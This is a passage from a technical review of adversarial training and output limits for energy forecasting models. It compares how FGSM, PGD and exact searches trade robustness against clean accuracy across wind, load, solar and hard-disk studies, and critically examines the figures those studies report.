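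*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes Danskin's Descent Direction, a 2023 method that combines the gradients of several bad perturbations. Here a mix of 45% and 55% gives a slope of zero, which is correct because w = 2 is already the best weight. The version of the theorem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for losses that are convex in the weights, gives the same answer because it treats every slope between −0.36 and 0.44 as valid, including zero. In ordinary training, a tie probably does limited damage, since the next round finds the opposite push and moves the weight back.

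### When the search is too weak

Adversarial training can only reduce the loss on perturbations that its search finds. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on small colour photographs perturbed with FGSM, the one-step method. It classified 87% of clean photographs correctly and 91% of those attacked with FGSM, but none of those attacked with seven-step PGD. It did better on the FGSM photographs than on clean ones because FGSM produces a narrow set of perturbations, which a network can learn to recognise. This is less of a problem when the allowed perturbations are small, because the network is close to linear over that range and FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

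More steps make the search stronger. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 steps for their wind models after checking that 200 did not make the attack more successful.

For a small network, it is possible to find the exact maximum. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, trained a load model against an attacker who blocks weather inputs instead of changing them, so the operator has to fill the gaps with zeros or averages. They found the most harmful set of inputs to block with an optimisation program that uses yes-or-no variables to represent whether each unit in the network is on or off. The attacker could block only six inputs, which allows 64 combinations, so trying them all would also have worked. Trying every combination is impossible when an attacker can change thousands of wind speeds by any amount within ±ε.

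### The linear case

Linear models need no search because the maximum has a formula. The attacker can move the forecast by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and does most harm by pushing it further in the direction in which it is already wrong. The worst-case squared loss is therefore

(|residual| + ε × sum of absolute weights)².

For the earlier forecast, this is (0.2 + 0.35)² = 0.3025. Expanding the square gives 0.04 + 0.14 + 0.1225. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two grow with the weights. So adversarial training of a linear model is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, which resembles LASSO. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training and LASSO gave almost indistinguishable weights as the penalty's strength varied.

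The penalty makes the model rely less on its inputs, including the informative ones. Suppose a town's load differs from its average by 2x + n, in units of 100 MW. Temperature, x, is +1 on warm days and −1 on cool days, while n is randomly +1 or −1 because of factors missing from the model's inputs. Ordinary training finds the correct weight of 2 for x, and the typical error (RMSE) is 100 MW. An attacker who can change x by 0.5 can raise this error to 200 MW.

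Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 reduces the weight on temperature to 1.2. The error under attack falls to 179 MW, but the clean error rises to 128 MW because the model now underestimates the effect of temperature even when there is no attack.

The unexplained part n causes this loss of accuracy. If n were always zero, the best weight at ε = 0.5 would still be 2. The middle term of the penalty is 2 × |residual| × ε × the sum of absolute weights, so it grows with the model's errors. Robustness therefore tends to reduce accuracy more where the quantity is hard to predict.

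Once ε exceeds 1 in this example, the attacker can make a warm day look cooler than average. The best weight is then zero, and the model forecasts average load whatever the temperature. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that every linear model has such a threshold. Similarly, the smallest image networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

Adversarial training can sometimes make a model more robust with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Suppose a and b are two temperature forecasts that hardly ever differ. On clean data, 10a − 9b and a alone give almost the same forecast, but an attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.1 can move the first by 1.9 and the second by only 0.1. Ordinary training may produce either model, while adversarial training tends to produce the second.

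In a neural network, which has no fixed weight for each input, the slopes around each record play the same role, and adversarial training keeps them small. Adversarial training can also lead a network to use thresholds. In one of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way on handwritten digits, the first layer became a set of thresholds that removed any perturbation of sufficiently dark pixels. When they built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

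### Clean data, perturbed data or both

Heinrich and colleagues trained their wind models only on perturbed records. Xu and Teng added up three equally weighted losses: one on clean data, one under the attack that raises the forecast most, and one under the attack that lowers it most. The clean-data loss is meant to protect accuracy when inputs haven't been manipulated. They also suggest unequal weights, because in their tests lowering the forecast was much easier than raising it.

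The town's load model shows the effect of mixing. The table also includes training on random noise, which changes x by +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability.

| Training data | Weight on temperature | Clean error | Error under the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 2.00 | 100 MW | 200 MW |
| Half clean loss, half worst-case loss | 1.56 | 109 MW | 183 MW |
| Worst-case only | 1.20 | 128 MW | 179 MW |
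| Random noise | 1.60 | 108 MW | 184 MW |

In this case, training on a mix of clean and adversarial data achieves most of the robustness gained by training on adversarial data alone, with about a third of the loss of accuracy. A developer who expects attacks to be rare therefore has good reason to include clean data.

### Random noise and weight penalties

In the table, random noise gives nearly the same result as the mix without a search. This is because the model has only one input, and half of all random changes to it push the forecast in the most harmful direction. With many inputs, the effects of random changes mostly cancel, so noise would work less well.

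If each input to a linear model moves by +ε or −ε at random, this noise adds, on average, ε² times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With 241 inputs, weights of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.024. The worst perturbation of the same size adds at least 2.41², or about 5.8, which is 241 times as much. Training on noise would therefore hardly discourage these weights unless the noise were more than 15 times larger than the attack.

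The same is true of neural networks with many inputs. Heinrich and colleagues attacked their model for the whole of Germany by trying 100 random perturbations for each record and keeping the worst. This barely changed the error, while PGD with the same budget multiplied it by almost nine. They did not train on random noise, but a model can't learn much about harmful perturbations from it because it so rarely contains any.

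The formula for noise is the penalty used in ridge regression, a relative of LASSO that penalises squared weights. Developers can therefore get much of the effect of adversarial training in a linear model from ordinary weight penalties. The practical difference is in how they choose the strength. LASSO's penalty has no direct physical meaning, and its best setting depends on how noisy the data are. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that, for adversarial training with a limit on each input, the setting with the best theoretical error bounds doesn't depend on the amount of noise.

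Adversarial training directly reduces a neural network's sensitivity to input changes near real data. A penalty on the weights is cruder because it shrinks them whether or not they make the forecast sensitive there.

### Generating the perturbations only once

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, avoid the repeated search altogether. Their network predicts the next day's average load from the last 168 hourly loads. Before training starts, they alter the records with one of three templates:

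- Scaling multiplies a run of consecutive hours by a fixed factor.
- Ramping makes the change grow hour by hour and then shrink again, which is less noticeable.
- Random alteration multiplies a random selection of hours by a fixed factor.

The altered records then stay the same throughout training. Tang and colleagues call this accelerated adversarial training.

They chose the settings by trial, discarding any that pushed the percentage error on clean data above 10% (the ordinary network's was 7.6%). For each template, they kept the setting that did best under attacks of the same type at various strengths, and then they picked the template that did best under all three types. For the scaling template, they kept the setting that doubles the last two hours of each window. They made these choices on the same 2006 data they used for the final test, so the results probably look somewhat better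 than they would on new data.

Training on templates prepares a model for crude attacks by someone who doesn't know the model, and these attacks can be far larger than a typical ε allows. It doesn't solve the min-max problem, because it involves no search for the directions in which a particular model is most sensitive. Tang and colleagues argue that a search is hardly necessary because any change in the inputs changes a load forecast. Any change does affect the forecast, but the size of the effect also matters.

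A fixed template can also make a network misread clean data. Tang and colleagues describe adding altered data to the training set, but their update formula contains only altered records. If the values for the last two hours are doubled in every record, the network can learn to halve them, even when they haven't been altered. Varying the multiplier and the hours altered from record to record would prevent this.

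### Choosing ε in physical units

When inputs are standardised, the largest allowed change in physical units is ε times the input's standard deviation. If temperature has a standard deviation of 8°C and load has one of 1,000 MW, ε = 0.1 allows changes of up to 0.8°C and 100 MW. Protecting this model against the 4°F (about 2.2°C) changes in the Swiss experiments would require an ε of about 0.28 for temperature.

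Xu and Teng instead scale their weather inputs to run from 0 to 1, so ε is a fraction of the whole range. If temperatures run from −10°C to 35°C, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 4.5°C, more than five times as much as in the standardised example.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found no rigorous argument for the values of ε usually used in image research and suggests that they are purely empirical. It also warns that a model that is more robust than another at one ε may be less robust at a different one.

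Energy data provide a better basis for choosing the perturbation budget, ε. Heinrich and colleagues, for instance, based their wind speed limit of 0.5 m/s on a turbine's power curve. Adversarial training teaches the model to give the same forecast for every input within the budget, so an ε of 3 m/s would teach it to ignore differences in wind speed that change power output.

The operator's data checks suggest a lower limit for ε. If they reliably catch temperature changes above 2°C, the model still has to withstand changes up to 2°C. ε can also differ between inputs. Xu and Teng don't let the attacker change the date and hour, because the operator can verify them. ε should also be zero for solar output at midnight.

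### What it costs to compute

The search accounts for most of the extra computing. An ordinary update runs the model forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient. Each search step needs another forward and backward run, so training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computing as ordinary training. The multiples below are calculated from this count, not from measured times.

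| Training method | Search steps per record | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or random noise | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM in every round | 1 | 2 |
| PGD for colour photographs (Mądry and colleagues) | 7 | 8 |
| PGD for handwritten digits (Mądry and colleagues) | 40 | 41 |
| PGD for wind power (Heinrich and colleagues) | 100 | 101 |

Adding a clean loss requires one more run per update, and searching separately for the highest and lowest forecast doubles the computation needed for the search. Restarting PGD from several random points would multiply that computation again, but Mądry and colleagues see no benefit in this during training, because each record gets a new starting point the next time it comes up. Robust training also needed more capacity in their experiments, and larger networks can increase the computation further.

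The method of Tang and colleagues uses fixed templates, which require no search, so it should take about as long as ordinary training, or twice as long if the altered records are added to the clean ones. But they don't compare training times, and the 16 milliseconds they report is the time to produce one output.

Exact searches are slower. Xu and Teng's took about 50 milliseconds per record, or about half an hour for one pass through their 32,000 records. Running the searches in parallel cut each pass to 1.7 minutes, so their 150 passes would take a little over four hours instead of about three days.

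The extra computation is manageable for most forecasting models because they are small. If ordinary training takes two minutes, adversarial training with 100 search steps takes about three hours and twenty minutes. An operator who refits a price model every morning before the auction may not have that long, and would need to use fewer steps or train less often. Adversarial training does not increase the time needed to produce a forecast.

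## What adversarial training gains and costs in energy forecasting

In energy forecasting studies, adversarial training has reduced error under attack by anywhere from nothing to a factor of six. It made one national wind model 19% less accurate on clean data, while other studies report no loss. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models and datasets, and some comes from how the researchers trained and tested the models.

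### Two wind power models

Heinrich and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a deep convolutional network design from image recognition, on weather maps and onshore wind output for all of Germany from January 2019 to June 2021. They split the data into eight periods, each with about five months for training and three for testing. They also trained a small LSTM for each of ten wind farms in Australia, using data from 2012 and 2013.

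Both kinds of model faced the same white-box PGD attack with ε = 0.15 (about 0.5 m/s). The attacker could change only the wind speeds. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model | Training | Clean error | Error under random noise | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |
| Germany | Adversarial | 6.22% | 6.21% | 7.77% |
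| Single farms | Ordinary | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Single farms | Adversarial | 13.24% | 13.29% | 14.99% |

For 60 GW of capacity, close to Germany's total at the time, the attack raises the ordinary model's typical error from 3.1 GW to 27.7 GW. Adversarial training reduces the error under attack to 4.7 GW but adds 0.6 GW to the error when there is no attack.

If harm is proportional to the typical error, adversarial training is worthwhile for the national model once an attacker manipulates more than about 2.5% of forecasts. For the single farms, it raises the error on clean inputs by 0.34 percentage points and reduces the error under attack by only 0.31 points, so it would be worthwhile only if attackers manipulated more than half of all forecasts.

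The paper gives only averages over the ten farms, so its figures need some caution. Clean error varies between farms with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, far more than the 0.34 points that adversarial training adds.

### A score for targeted attacks

RMSE measures how wrong a forecast is but not whether the attacker got the forecast they wanted. Heinrich and colleagues therefore proposed the Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS), which has two parts and runs from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust).

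The performance score (PRS) measures how much the attack increases the error:

PRS = exp(1 − error under attack ÷ clean error).

The deformation score (DRS) measures how far the attack moves the forecast towards the attacker's target:

DRS = exp(1 − distance to target before the attack ÷ distance after it).

Errors and distances are both RMSEs, and each score is capped at 1. If the attacker wants the forecast to fall within a range, only the part outside the range counts as distance. The total is

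TARS = (1 + β²) × PRS × DRS ÷ (β² × PRS + DRS),

where β sets how much weight the deformation score gets. With β = 1, TARS is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low whenever either of them is low.

Suppose a wind farm will produce 45% of its capacity, the clean forecast is 50%, and an attacker wants the forecast to be 80%. The attack raises the forecast to 60%. The error triples from 5 to 15 points, so PRS is exp(−2), or 0.14. The distance to the target shrinks from 30 to 20 points, so DRS is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. TARS is 0.22, a poor score even though the attack moved the forecast only a third of the way to the target.

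Heinrich and colleagues tested eight goals: four ranges of output and four patterns over the eight-hour forecast.

| Attacker's goal | Germany, ordinary | Germany, adversarial | Farms, ordinary | Farms, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% of capacity | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 25–50% | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 50–75% | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 75–100% | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
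| Rising output | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Falling output | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Constant output | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Zigzag | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

An attacker could make the ordinary national model forecast almost anything, including a zigzag that no real weather would produce. After adversarial training, at least three quarters of the forecasts scored above 0.55 against each of the four patterns, although the attack still succeeded on some forecasts.

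TARS can mislead when used to compare models because its performance score (PRS) divides by the model's own clean error, so a less accurate model scores better for the same increase in error. The attack added 2.4 points to the farm models' error of 12.90%, which gives a PRS of about 0.83. The same increase on the national model's 5.24% would give only 0.63. Adversarial training also raises the clean error, which makes the trained model look slightly more robust than it is. TARS is therefore best read alongside the RMSE.

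### Why the national model was so vulnerable

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The national model uses 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it predicts, while a farm model uses only one, so their explanation fits the formula for linear models.

The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, however. The farm models also use past power output, which the attacker couldn't change. They are much smaller networks and had about three times as many months of training data. An attacker who could also falsify the farm's power measurements might do more damage than in these tests.

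The farm model's responses to attack are also more physically plausible than the national model's. In one example, the attack needed ε = 3.0, or roughly 10 m/s, before a farm forecast closely matched the attacker's target. The false wind speeds then often had the same shape as the false power forecast, as they would at a real turbine. The national model's error grew by about 41% of capacity under attack, roughly four times the largest change in output that a turbine's power curve would allow. Most of its sensitivity therefore had no physical basis, which probably explains why adversarial training could remove so much of it while raising error on clean data by less than one percentage point.

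As an alternative, Heinrich and colleagues suggest adding up robust forecasts for individual wind farms to get a regional forecast. They did not test whether this would be as accurate as a forecast from weather maps.

### The untargeted search missed worse perturbations

The national model was trained only against untargeted attacks, so its training included none of the eight goals in the table. The training still protected it against attacks with those goals, but the performance scores show a problem with the 7.77% figure.

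An untargeted attack searches for the perturbation that causes the largest error. If the search succeeds, no targeted attack with the same budget can cause a larger error. This held for the farm models. For the adversarially trained national model, however, the average PRS was 0.82 under the untargeted attack but only 0.61 to 0.66 under targeted attacks for five of the eight goals. These scores correspond to error increases of roughly 20% and 40 to 50%, respectively. The untargeted search therefore missed more harmful perturbations, and the true worst-case error must be higher than 7.77%.

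A likely reason is that the search pushes the forecast further in the direction it is already wrong. Suppose the model forecasts 20% of capacity and the true value is 22%. The search lowers the forecast, perhaps to 15%, for an error of 7 points. Raising it to 35% would give an error of 13 points, but the error would first fall to zero as the forecast rose to 22%, so a search that always moves to increase the error never reaches 35%. Training used the same search, so it may have included too few large shifts in the other direction.

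One remedy is to search for the highest and the lowest possible forecast separately and keep the worse of the two.

### Training against missing inputs

Xu and Teng searched in both directions when they trained their load-forecasting network against blocked weather inputs, which the operator replaces with zeros or averages. The network predicts hourly load in a metropolitan area from six weather inputs and the date and time.

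In their optimisation program, a yes-or-no variable for each weather input records whether the attacker blocks it, and a constraint limits the number blocked. The network itself is harder to include, because each of its hidden units outputs z = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs. The program represents each unit with another yes-or-no variable, v, and four linear conditions:

- z ≥ 0
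- z ≥ a
- z ≤ u × v
- z ≤ a − l × (1 − v)

Here l and u are numbers chosen so that a always lies between them. The conditions force z to equal a when v = 1 and to be zero when v = 0. A standard solver can then find the exact highest and lowest forecasts. If l and u are too close together, the solver may miss the true worst case, and if they are too far apart, it becomes slow.

Blocking more inputs didn't always do more harm. When the operator filled gaps with averages and the attacker wanted to lower the forecast, the worst attack usually blocked three inputs, even when the attacker could block all six. Filling gaps with zeros was more harmful than filling them with averages. With averages, blocking inputs lowered forecasts more than changing every weather input by up to a fifth of its range, the largest change Xu and Teng considered realistic.

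Adversarial training generally reduced the median shift caused by these attacks by more than 50%. It also raised the percentage error on clean test data from 6.07% to 6.95% for the model trained with zeros and to 6.88% for the one trained with averages. Xu and Teng describe this as an increase of about 1%, meaning one percentage point, but relative to the original error it is 13 to 15%.

Xu and Teng's 50% figure is based on how far an attack moves the forecast from the model's own clean forecast, not from the actual load. By that measure, a model that always predicted average load would count as perfectly robust. They also split the hours at random between training and testing and kept the version of each model that did best on the test data. Both choices make the clean errors look lower than they would be on future data, but they apply to both the ordinary and the adversarially trained model.

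Unlike other defences, this one helps an operator even if nobody ever attacks, because weather measurements also go missing when equipment fails. That benefit partly offsets the loss of accuracy.

### Household power and hard disks

The largest claimed gains are error reductions of 72.41% on electricity data and 94.81% on hard-disk data, reported by Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. They trained one LSTM to predict a household's daily power use from about 1,400 days of data, and another to predict how many days remain before a hard disk fails.

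They attacked both models with FGSM and BIM at five budgets. To defend against the attacks, they added perturbed records to the training data and retrained. The table gives the RMSE on scaled data. The ordinary model's error under attack is averaged over the five budgets.

| Data and attack | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, FGSM | 0.076 | 0.241 | 0.076 | 0.085 |
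| Household, BIM | 0.076 | 0.291 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| Hard disks, FGSM | 0.072 | 0.213 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| Hard disks, BIM | 0.072 | 0.249 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The published figures give a 72.41% reduction only if the ordinary model's error under BIM (0.291) is compared with the retrained model's error on clean data (0.080). When both models are under attack, the reduction is 67%. For hard disks, this correction makes little difference because the retrained model's error is almost the same with and without an attack.

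The hard-disk result has a different problem. Retraining cut the error on clean data by 82%, which robustness alone can't explain. The ordinary model was probably poorly trained, since its error on the validation data was about 12 times its error on the test data. The extra records, or the extra training that came with them, may have produced a better model, so much of the 94.81% may have nothing to do with defending against attacks.

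Krishan and colleagues also don't state whether they computed new perturbations against the retrained models. This matters because a model can look robust to old perturbations while remaining just as vulnerable to new ones. Suppose a forecast is 10a, and a second input b carries the same information but has a weight of zero. If an attacker can change an input by up to ε = 0.1, changing a can shift the forecast by 1. Retraining then moves all the weight to b, so the forecast becomes 10b. The old perturbation changes only a, so it has no effect and the new model looks perfectly robust. An attacker who computes a new perturbation changes b instead and still shifts the forecast by 1.

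If the test reused old perturbations, the two right-hand columns show how well the retrained models resist an attack designed for a different model. They would be weak evidence of how well the retrained models resist an attacker who has access to them.

### Studies that report no loss of accuracy

In *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict faults in a 3 MW turbine 30 minutes ahead. Their attacker falsifies wind speed readings without using gradients. A scaling attack multiplies five consecutive readings by a fixed factor, and a pulse attack multiplies single readings. For adversarial training, they altered 30% of the training data in these two ways, using a factor of 1.6.

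The table gives the share of correct predictions before and after adversarial training. The attacks used a factor of 1.8. XGBoost and random forest both combine many decision trees.

| Model | Clean | Scaling attack | Pulse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.3% → 94.3% | 80.3% → 93.7% | 80.2% → 93.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.0% → 99.0% | 96.3% → 99.0% | 96.2% → 96.1% |
| Random forest | 99.3% → 99.3% | 93.1% → 99.2% | 92.6% → 92.9% |

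The LSTM recovered almost all its lost accuracy. The tree models recovered fully from scaling attacks but barely improved against pulse attacks, even though the paper's conclusion reports more than 98.9% accuracy for XGBoost under severe attacks. The difference between the two attacks is puzzling because the tree models appear to process one record at a time, so an altered reading should affect them the same way whether or not its neighbours were also altered.

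Adversarial training plausibly didn't reduce accuracy because the models also receive the turbine's power output, rotation speed and blade angle, which together reveal much about the wind. A model can therefore learn to rely less on the wind speed sensor and lose little accuracy. This wouldn't work if an attacker could falsify all the sensors at once. The results are also suspiciously close, since none of the three clean accuracies changed by more than 0.01 percentage points, and retraining a neural network usually changes its accuracy by more than that through chance alone.

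Tusher and colleagues compared adversarial training with a second defence, an autoencoder that reconstructs the sensor data to resemble normal operation before they reach the LSTM. The autoencoder lowered accuracy on clean data to 90.1%. Under a mixture of both attacks at a factor of 1.8, the LSTM was right 88.9% of the time with the autoencoder and 93.7% with adversarial training.

Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) make the other claim of a defence without a trade-off in *FEMUS-Nowcast*, which estimates a solar installation's output from photographs of the sky. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 values. They limited ε to 0.02 so that the altered images would still look normal. Even so, the strongest attack multiplied the RMSE of the models they tested by 5 to 16. For an existing network, SUNSET, the error rose from 0.80 to 4.00 kW on sunny days and from 3.32 to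 6.66 kW on cloudy days.

They then trained their own network on a mix of 80% clean data and 20% data perturbed with FGSM or PGD, and they report no loss of accuracy in any scenario. However, they found that FGSM, which takes one step, did more damage than PGD, which takes several. With the same budget and a sensible step size, PGD should do at least about as much damage as FGSM, so their PGD attack was probably too weak, and testing with a weak attack can make a model appear robust when it isn't.

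In an earlier study of solar forecasting from sensor data, by contrast, training with PGD made the model more robust but less accurate on clean data, according to Tusher and colleagues.

### Why the accuracy costs differ

The table shows how perturbed data was used in training and how the error on clean data changed. For turbine faults, this error is the share of wrong predictions.

| Forecast | Perturbed data in training | Change in clean error |
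|---|---|---|
| German wind output | All records, new search in every round | +19% |
| Single wind farms | All records, new search in every round | +3% |
| Metropolitan load | Clean loss plus two worst-case losses, new search in every round | +13 to 15% |
| Household power | Perturbed records added to the data | 0 to +5% |
| Hard disks | Perturbed records added to the data | −71 to −82% |
| Turbine faults | 30% of records, fixed templates | None |
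| Solar output from sky images | 20% of records, FGSM and PGD | None reported |

Differences in the attack budget, the maximum change allowed to each input, don't explain the pattern. The household study allowed changes of up to a quarter of each input's range, while the German wind study allowed only 0.15 standard deviations. Training with a larger budget should reduce accuracy more, but the household model's accuracy fell by at most 5% and the German model's by 19%.

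The strength of the test attack can't explain it either, because clean error is measured on unmanipulated inputs. The strength of the training attack does matter. A weak training attack reduces accuracy only slightly but gives little protection. If the test attack is also weak, the defence seems to protect the model with little loss of accuracy.

Comparisons within a single study, where the data and the model stay the same, give mixed evidence on whether training against a stronger attack reduces accuracy more. Xu and Teng's model lost slightly more accuracy when trained against zero-filled gaps, which are more harmful, than against average-filled ones. The household model lost accuracy when trained against BIM but not against the weaker FGSM. On the hard-disk data, however, training against BIM gave a lower clean error than training against FGSM.

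The share of perturbed data probably matters more. In the earlier example of a town's load model, giving the worst-case loss a weight of only 20% raises the clean error from 100 to 102 MW, an increase that noise could easily hide in a real experiment. But the error under attack falls only from 200 to 191 MW. Compared with training on worst-case data alone, this gives about two fifths of the reduction in error under attack and about one fifteenth of the increase in clean error.

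A small loss of accuracy is therefore believable when only 20 or 30% of the training data is perturbed. Near-perfect resistance to every attack is much less believable for such a model, unless it has redundant inputs, as in the turbine study.

The trade-off also depends on the type of model. Heinrich and colleagues used the same attack, budget and training method for both of their models, and adversarial training worsened forecasts on unmanipulated data by 19% for one and 3% for the other. The model with the larger loss also had far more to gain. Operators should therefore measure the trade-off on their own data, since a figure from another study is a poor guide to their own results.

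### Attacks and budgets absent from training

An attacker may use a different attack from the one the developer trained against. The turbine study tested this case most directly. The LSTM trained with a scaling factor of 1.6 was 94.0% accurate under scaling by 1.4 and 93.7% under scaling by 1.8, so moderate changes in strength made little difference. The researchers also added random amounts to the wind speeds, a change the models had not seen in training. Both tree models stayed above 98% accuracy and the LSTM above 90%. But the results cover only the adversarially trained models, and random changes are usually far less harmful than deliberately chosen ones.

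Xu and Teng found that a model trained against zero-filled gaps could resist average-filled gaps better than the model trained specifically for them. Zero-filled gaps are the stronger attack, and training against them evidently prepared the model for average-filled gaps as well.

Krishan and colleagues found a case where a defence set for larger perturbations increased the model's error under smaller ones, perhaps because it had made the model less accurate in general. Their alternative defence perturbs the gradients inside the network during training. They set its strength to 7 on a scale from 0 to 255, the average of the budgets they expected. When they attacked the hard-disk model with FGSM at ε = 3, its error was 0.142 with the defence and 0.124 without any defence. Choosing random strengths between 3 and 11 didn't help.

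The sky-image study names two further attacks, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, to test whether the protection carries over. I-FGSM, as the paper defines it, follows the same steps as the paper's version of PGD, so it isn't a new kind of attack, although different settings could make it stronger. MI-FGSM adds momentum, meaning that each step also depends on the directions of earlier steps, which helps the search escape a poor local maximum. This makes it a more useful test, but it still uses gradients and makes small changes to every pixel.

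Heinrich and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models only at the budget used in training, so their results don't show whether the national model's error grows gradually or suddenly once an attacker exceeds 0.5 m/s. An operator needs to know this because the budget is the developer's assumption, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it.

### Large pretrained models

None of these five studies covers large pretrained time-series models, which are trained on many unrelated series and then applied to local data with little or no further training. The results above may not apply to these models, because they may respond to their inputs quite differently from a small model trained on a single task.

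Adversarial training would also be harder to use because it changes a model's weights, which an operator who only sends data to someone else's model can't do. If the developer publishes the weights, the operator can continue training on perturbed local data. But an attacker can then also compute gradients for the original model, and perturbations designed for that model may still work on the adapted version.

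### From forecast error to the cost of decisions

The five studies measure forecast errors, distances to a target or shares of correct predictions. None calculates how much money adversarial training saves or costs, and none deals with electricity prices. The deformation score comes closest to measuring what matters for decisions, since it shows whether an attacker can impose a chosen pattern. The error on unmanipulated inputs may also be a poor measure of the training's cost, because less accurate forecasts cost a plant money only when they change its schedule.

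Demand response saved the hydrogen plant in Kortmann and Cramer's study €896,000 in one month. Suppose adversarial training removed all the extra cost of a mirror attack but made forecasts less accurate, which reduced the savings by 1%, or about €9,000 a month. The training would then pay off only if attacks with ε = 0.1, which cost the plant €40,900, occurred in more than about 22% of months. For attacks with ε = 0.5, which cost €785,500, the threshold would be slightly more than 1% of months.

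The 1% is invented. To measure the real figure, researchers would have to feed forecasts from an ordinary and an adversarially trained price model into the same scheduling program, with and without an attack, and compare the electricity bills.

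## Keeping forecasts within plausible ranges

An output limit keeps a forecast, or its rate of change, within a range that the operator considers plausible. Unlike adversarial training, it does not change the model's weights. Output limits require almost no computation, and an operator can apply several of them to a model that someone else trained and runs.

| Method | Information needed | When it acts |
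|---|---|---|
| Clipping to a fixed range | Lowest and highest plausible values | After the forecast |
| Bounded final layer | The same values, chosen before training | In training and in every forecast |
| Limits that depend on time or weather | Location, calendar, installed capacity, sometimes weather data | Usually after the forecast |
| Limit on hourly change | A trusted recent value and the largest plausible change | After the forecast |
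| Physical model with a bounded correction | Equations and plant data | In training and in every forecast |
| Physics term in the training loss | Equations | In training only |

### Clipping and its guarantee

Clipping replaces any forecast outside a range with the nearest end of the range. For a forecast f and limits a and b,

clip(f) = min(b, max(a, f)).

For a 60 MW wind farm with limits of 0 and 60, a forecast of 75 MW becomes 60, a forecast of −4 becomes 0, and a forecast of 30 stays as it is.

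Suppose the true value y lies between a and b. The clipped forecast lies between them too, and two numbers in the same range can't be further apart than its width. Therefore

|clip(f) − y| ≤ b − a.

This holds for every model, every attack and every budget. Under the same condition, clipping never makes a forecast worse. If f is above b, lowering it to b brings it closer to y, because y is at or below b. The same argument applies at the lower end.

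The guarantee is weak when the range is wide. For the wind farm, it limits the error only to 60 MW, the farm's entire installed capacity. The attack that raised the error of Heinrich and colleagues' national wind model to 46% of capacity would have stayed within an equivalent limit.

The guarantee also covers only forecast error, not the decision based on the forecast. In the four-hour example, with true prices of 40, 60, 80 and 100 €/MWh, adding 50 to every forecast price did no harm. If the operator caps forecasts at €100, the forecast becomes 90, 100, 100 and 100. Its mean absolute error falls from 50 to 27.5, but the last three hours look equally expensive. The scheduling program may therefore put extra production in the €100 hour, in which case the plant pays €280 instead of €240.

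### Building the limit into the network

A developer can also make it impossible for the network to produce a value outside the range. The last layer computes an unrestricted number z, and a final step squeezes it between a and b:

f = a + (b − a) ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

The guarantee is the same as for clipping, but the network learns with the limit in place. Clipping during training works less well because when a record's unclipped output is outside the range, small changes to the weights don't change the clipped output, so the network learns nothing from that record.

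The squeezing also weakens attacks on forecasts that are already near a limit. For the 60 MW wind farm, raising z from 3 to 4 lifts the forecast only from 57 to 59 MW, while raising it from 0 to 1 lifts it from 30 to 44 MW. The layer gives little protection in the middle of the range, where an attacker has the most room to move the forecast.

It also has practical drawbacks. The forecast never reaches either limit, so the model can't predict exactly zero for a solar plant at night. If a wind farm's owner adds turbines, the old upper limit becomes too low, so a developer would do better to forecast generation as a share of capacity.

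### Limits that depend on time and weather

Physical knowledge can make the range much narrower at certain times. Solar output is zero between sunset and sunrise, and during the day it can't be much higher than under a cloudless sky. These limits depend on the sun's position, which an attacker can't falsify. If a 100 MW solar plant could produce at most 10 MW at a certain hour on a winter morning, capping the forecast at 10 MW reduces the largest possible error for that hour from 100 MW to 10 MW.

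Weather-based limits are less secure. Suppose the operator caps a wind power forecast at what the turbines could produce at the predicted wind speed. An attacker who raises the predicted wind speed also raises the cap, so the cap helps only when the forecast exceeds what the turbines could produce at the false wind speed.

The same physical limits apply to a price model's inputs, which include load, wind and solar forecasts. Kortmann and Cramer applied these limits to their own attacks by setting negative load, wind and solar values to zero. The untargeted attack tended to push solar forecasts below zero, so this step sometimes removed much of the attack, but that attack hardly raised the plants' costs anyway. The mirror attack was still harmful after the same filtering.

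### Limits on the rate of change

A rate limit clips the forecast to within a set distance of a reference value. If the reference is the previous hour's forecast, small errors can add up. With a limit of 2 GW an hour, a manipulated load forecast can be 10 GW away from the last measured load after five hours.

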